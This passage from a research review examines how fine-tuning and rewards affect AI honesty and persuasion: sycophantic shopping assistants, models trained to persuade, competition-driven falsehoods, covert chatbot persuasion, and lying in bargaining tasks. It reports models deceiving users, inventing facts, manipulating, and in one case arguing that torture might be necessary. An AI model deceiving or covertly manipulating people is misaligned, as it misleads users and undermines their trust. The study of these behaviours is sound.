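| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 59% | 74% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 63% | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 91% | 72% | 57% | 83% |

When the models answered without reasoning first, fine-tuning made both of them more helpful and more truthful. Liu and colleagues credit preference training, but the chat versions had also learned to imitate good answers, so either stage could have caused the improvement. With reasoning, fine-tuning still made the models more helpful but barely changed how often their statements were true. The fine-tuned Mixtral became much less truthful when it reasoned. In one example, it identified the best mushroom and then recommended it by giving the colour green a false score.

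In a second experiment, the guide had to say a given message or stay silent, and many of the messages were either false but helpful or true but unhelpful. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices:

value of a message = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

For Mixtral, the weight on helpfulness, λ, fell from 1 in the base version to 0.08 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may mainly have taught the model to choose between messages at all, rather than moved it from prioritising only helpfulness to prioritising mostly honesty. Of the messages the base version selected, 30 per cent were true and 60 per cent were helpful. The figures were almost the same for the base version of Llama 2, at 31 and 59 per cent, and it selected every message it was given. The base version of Mixtral may therefore not have been weighing honesty or helpfulness.

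People in the original experiment were often willing to say something false if it helped the tourist. Under neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo usually refused to say anything false, but it behaved more like the people when the researchers told it that only helpfulness mattered. Human raters may therefore approve of some false statements for cooperative reasons.

### What raters reward and what they can see

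The shopping and mushroom studies differ in how the models were trained. Researchers trained the shopping assistant on the same task they used to test it, with a rater that preferred good news and could not check whether it was true. The mushroom guides had only general fine-tuning, which covers many questions where a rater can recognise a wrong answer. Nobody rewarded the guides for pleasing tourists, and they could often help them with true information alone. But the studies also used different models and measures, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

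*RLHS* provides stronger evidence because it kept the model and the task the same and changed what the rater knew. When the rater learned the outcome before judging, the average value of a purchase went from negative to positive. But a rater may know that a user is wrong and still prefer the reply that agrees with the user. Developers who want honest answers therefore need raters who can find out what is true and who reward accurate replies.

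Delaying the user's rating helps only if something happens in the meantime to expose the chatbot's mistake. If the chatbot says a television is OLED when it isn't, the customer will eventually find out. But a man who hears that his dull wedding speech was moving may never learn otherwise, and would probably give the chatbot the same high rating a year later.

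## Training models to persuade

In the shopping experiments, persuasive claims were a side effect of rewarding the assistant for pleasing its customers. Developers can also train a model to persuade, by having it imitate persuasive arguments or by rewarding it when someone changes their mind or buys something. To find out whether this makes a model manipulative, researchers have to measure separately how often it tries to persuade, which tactics it uses, how far people's beliefs change, and whether what it says is true.

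### Unprompted persuasion

*Emergent Persuasion* tested whether a chat model that had learned to argue for harmless claims would start arguing for harmful ones. The researchers adapted an existing test with 600 claims, ranging from matters of taste to conspiracy theories and calls to hurt people. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and another language model judged whether the chat model's reply tried to convince the user. The original test told the chat model to persuade the user as if its life depended on it, but the researchers removed this instruction so that any attempt to persuade reflected the model's default behavior.

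They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model already fine-tuned for chat. They first tried steering its internal activity, as in the blackmail experiments. Patterns for evil, sycophancy and making things up gave the model those traits but did not consistently make it more persuasive. With the pattern for making things up, for example, attempts to promote conspiracy theories rose only from 24 to 28 per cent. Even a pattern derived from examples of persuasion had little effect.

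Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained one version of the model on malicious answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while playing an evil assistant. They trained another on about 1,000 arguments for uncontroversial claims, after removing 280 arguments that used deception. The table shows how often each version tried to convince the user.

| Type of claim | Before fine-tuning | After persuasive arguments | After malicious answers |
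|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Training on harmless arguments therefore made the model promote conspiracy theories almost as often as training on malicious answers did, but it rarely promoted plainly harmful acts. If the six categories of claim are equal in size, each has about 100 claims, so 4 per cent is about four claims. One of these claims recommended kidnapping and torturing someone's relative. The original model agreed with the user that this was wrong, while the fine-tuned model called the user's view "deeply troubling" and said such measures might sometimes be necessary.

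The model may simply have learned to contradict users. Users in this test always doubted the claim, so a model that contradicted them would appear to be promoting it. When a user saw little difference between freshly squeezed and bottled juice, the original model presented both sides, but the fine-tuned one argued that fresh juice was better. The test did not count arguments against a claim, so it can't show whether the model had become more argumentative in general. This explanation doesn't fit the version trained on malicious answers, which defended harmless facts only 6 per cent of the time, down from 91 per cent.

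The experiment covers one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, and no human checked the judge's decisions. It measures only attempts to persuade. Since the starting model was already a chat model, the 23 per cent for conspiracy theories does not show what a base model would do.

### Rewarding changes of mind

To reward a model for persuading people, developers need data on what changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports such data from three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group.

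The researchers then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade someone. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This method leaves the chat model unchanged, but it favours the same replies that training on the reward would. The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effect of both methods on open Llama models and compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI fine-tuned differently.

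| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasion | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points | +4.9 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Selecting replies raised the Llama models' average persuasive effect by about a third from the 7.3-point baseline that Hackenburg and colleagues reported. The gain from imitation was small enough to be due to chance. The two changes that clearly increased persuasion also reduced accuracy.

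The likely reason is that the more persuasive models made more factual claims. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The average effect was 10.6 points with this instruction, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. But only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions.

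The false claims themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that makes as many claims as it can may run out of facts it can state reliably.

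Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it contained 22.1, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. A listener in those conditions would therefore hear about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, and about 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9.

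### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves, training Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people with different personalities, simulated by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. They then trained the model to imitate the winning message and predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading or false claims.

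| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Misleading or false before | Misleading or false after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehood increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

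However, most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 in every thousand, and its sales barely improved. The study's most striking figure, a 189 per cent increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen on social media. El and Zou's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama.

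Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so competition for an audience does not always reward falsehood. El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, and these readers preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training worked on real readers, but not that they preferred the pitches because of false claims.

### Tactics and their effects

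A study by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that counting a model's manipulative tactics is not a reliable way to estimate how much it changes people's minds. In the study, Gemini 3 Pro discussed policy, finance or health with participants. In the policy conversations, the researchers looked for eight tactics, such as frightening people, making them feel guilty and inventing a deadline. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when they told it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive. Yet participants in the two groups were about equally likely to change their beliefs, sign a petition or donate part of their bonus.

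Some tactics may have backfired. Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it attacked other groups. But the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have used appeals to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The explicit instruction to manipulate did have an effect in some of the other conversations. More participants came away with stronger versions of their existing beliefs about investments, and more switched their preference between two health supplements. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear which tactics, if any, were responsible.

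*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in conversations about everyday problems. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the person dependent on it, or helpful, such as encouraging independence. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran several existing methods for detecting manipulation on the conversations, and the results had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a clear correlation, and it was weak, at 0.14.

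Shen and colleagues also had language models predict each person's new rating. GPT-4o's predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.46, so the real changes were not just noise. But this result can't be fairly compared with those of the detection methods, because GPT-4o also had each person's starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move down much further than up, and a model could use this without understanding the conversation.

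Models' tendency to manipulate also varies by task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 13,590 scenarios. They varied how far the instructions allowed manipulation, how much a model could gain from it, and how hard it would be to succeed honestly. When they ranked the models from most to least manipulative on five tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

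With only six models, one or two changes in rank can greatly alter a correlation. The tasks also measured different things. In the debates, a model's score was how far it moved the beliefs of a simulated jury. In the sales task, it was the share of its answers to a buyer's five questions that were misleading or false. The low correlation may therefore partly reflect the difference between being persuasive and being willing to mislead.

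The sales results depended mainly on the product. Models gave more misleading answers when the product had serious defects, much as the small rooms and the noise tempted the house seller to mislead. Penalties mattered more in a bargaining task, where each of two players stated how much it valued some tokens and a higher figure brought a larger share. When the penalty for exaggerating exceeded any possible gain, five of the models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that did not reason before answering, barely changed. Telling a model that its performance mattered had little effect in the tasks where Zaman and colleagues tried it.

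### How persuasive models are now

In written conversation, leading models are now more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

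The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and they remained about 4 points behind. But when the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead disappeared. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. This supports the earlier finding that models persuade largely by supplying information, although the limits also made the messages shorter and slower.

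The advantage extended to donations. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

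Participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation on a particular subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject has to come up during ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks for eight weeks. After four weeks, they instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever this would seem natural. Others used an ordinary chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

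| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although the more sensitive three-question scale suggests a small effect. The effect was small partly because 40 per cent of the participants never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the estimated effect on people who did encounter it was only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy in each conversation, compared with 212 when the argument was open.

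The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. The effect was 0.099 among participants whose ordinary conversations had included an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey. This group was not random, but the larger figure would be expected if the effect of a brief argument soon fades.

Covert persuasion can work when people discuss the subject at some length, so secrecy alone does not explain the weak result. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to be positive about social media with some people and balanced with others. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

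A company that wanted more influence could make its chatbot raise the subject more often, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. However, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained its chatbot to persuade might gain more influence.

### Information, accuracy and manipulation

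An openly persuasive conversation can change someone's mind without manipulating them. If a chatbot says what it is arguing for and gives accurate, relevant reasons, the listener can weigh and reject them. The covert chatbot changed fewer minds, but it is harder to defend because it concealed its purpose. We therefore can't judge whether a model is manipulative in the ethical sense by how much influence it has.

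People seem to respond to information whether or not it is true. In the experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied. Listeners may have been too busy reading long messages to check them, and most had no easy way to do so.

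A rough calculation shows how this affects training. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim went with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Suppose that each claim really adds this much, true or false, and that a model knows ten good facts about an issue. Ten invented claims would then earn it another 3 points. To make invention unprofitable, a developer who catches a share d of the false claims must subtract a penalty c for each one caught, such that

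d × c > 0.3

If the developer catches every false claim, any penalty above 0.3 points is enough. If it catches half, the penalty has to be above 0.6. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors with a penalty of this kind.

Checking each claim would still miss misleading omissions, such as the letting chatbot's silence about the nightclub.
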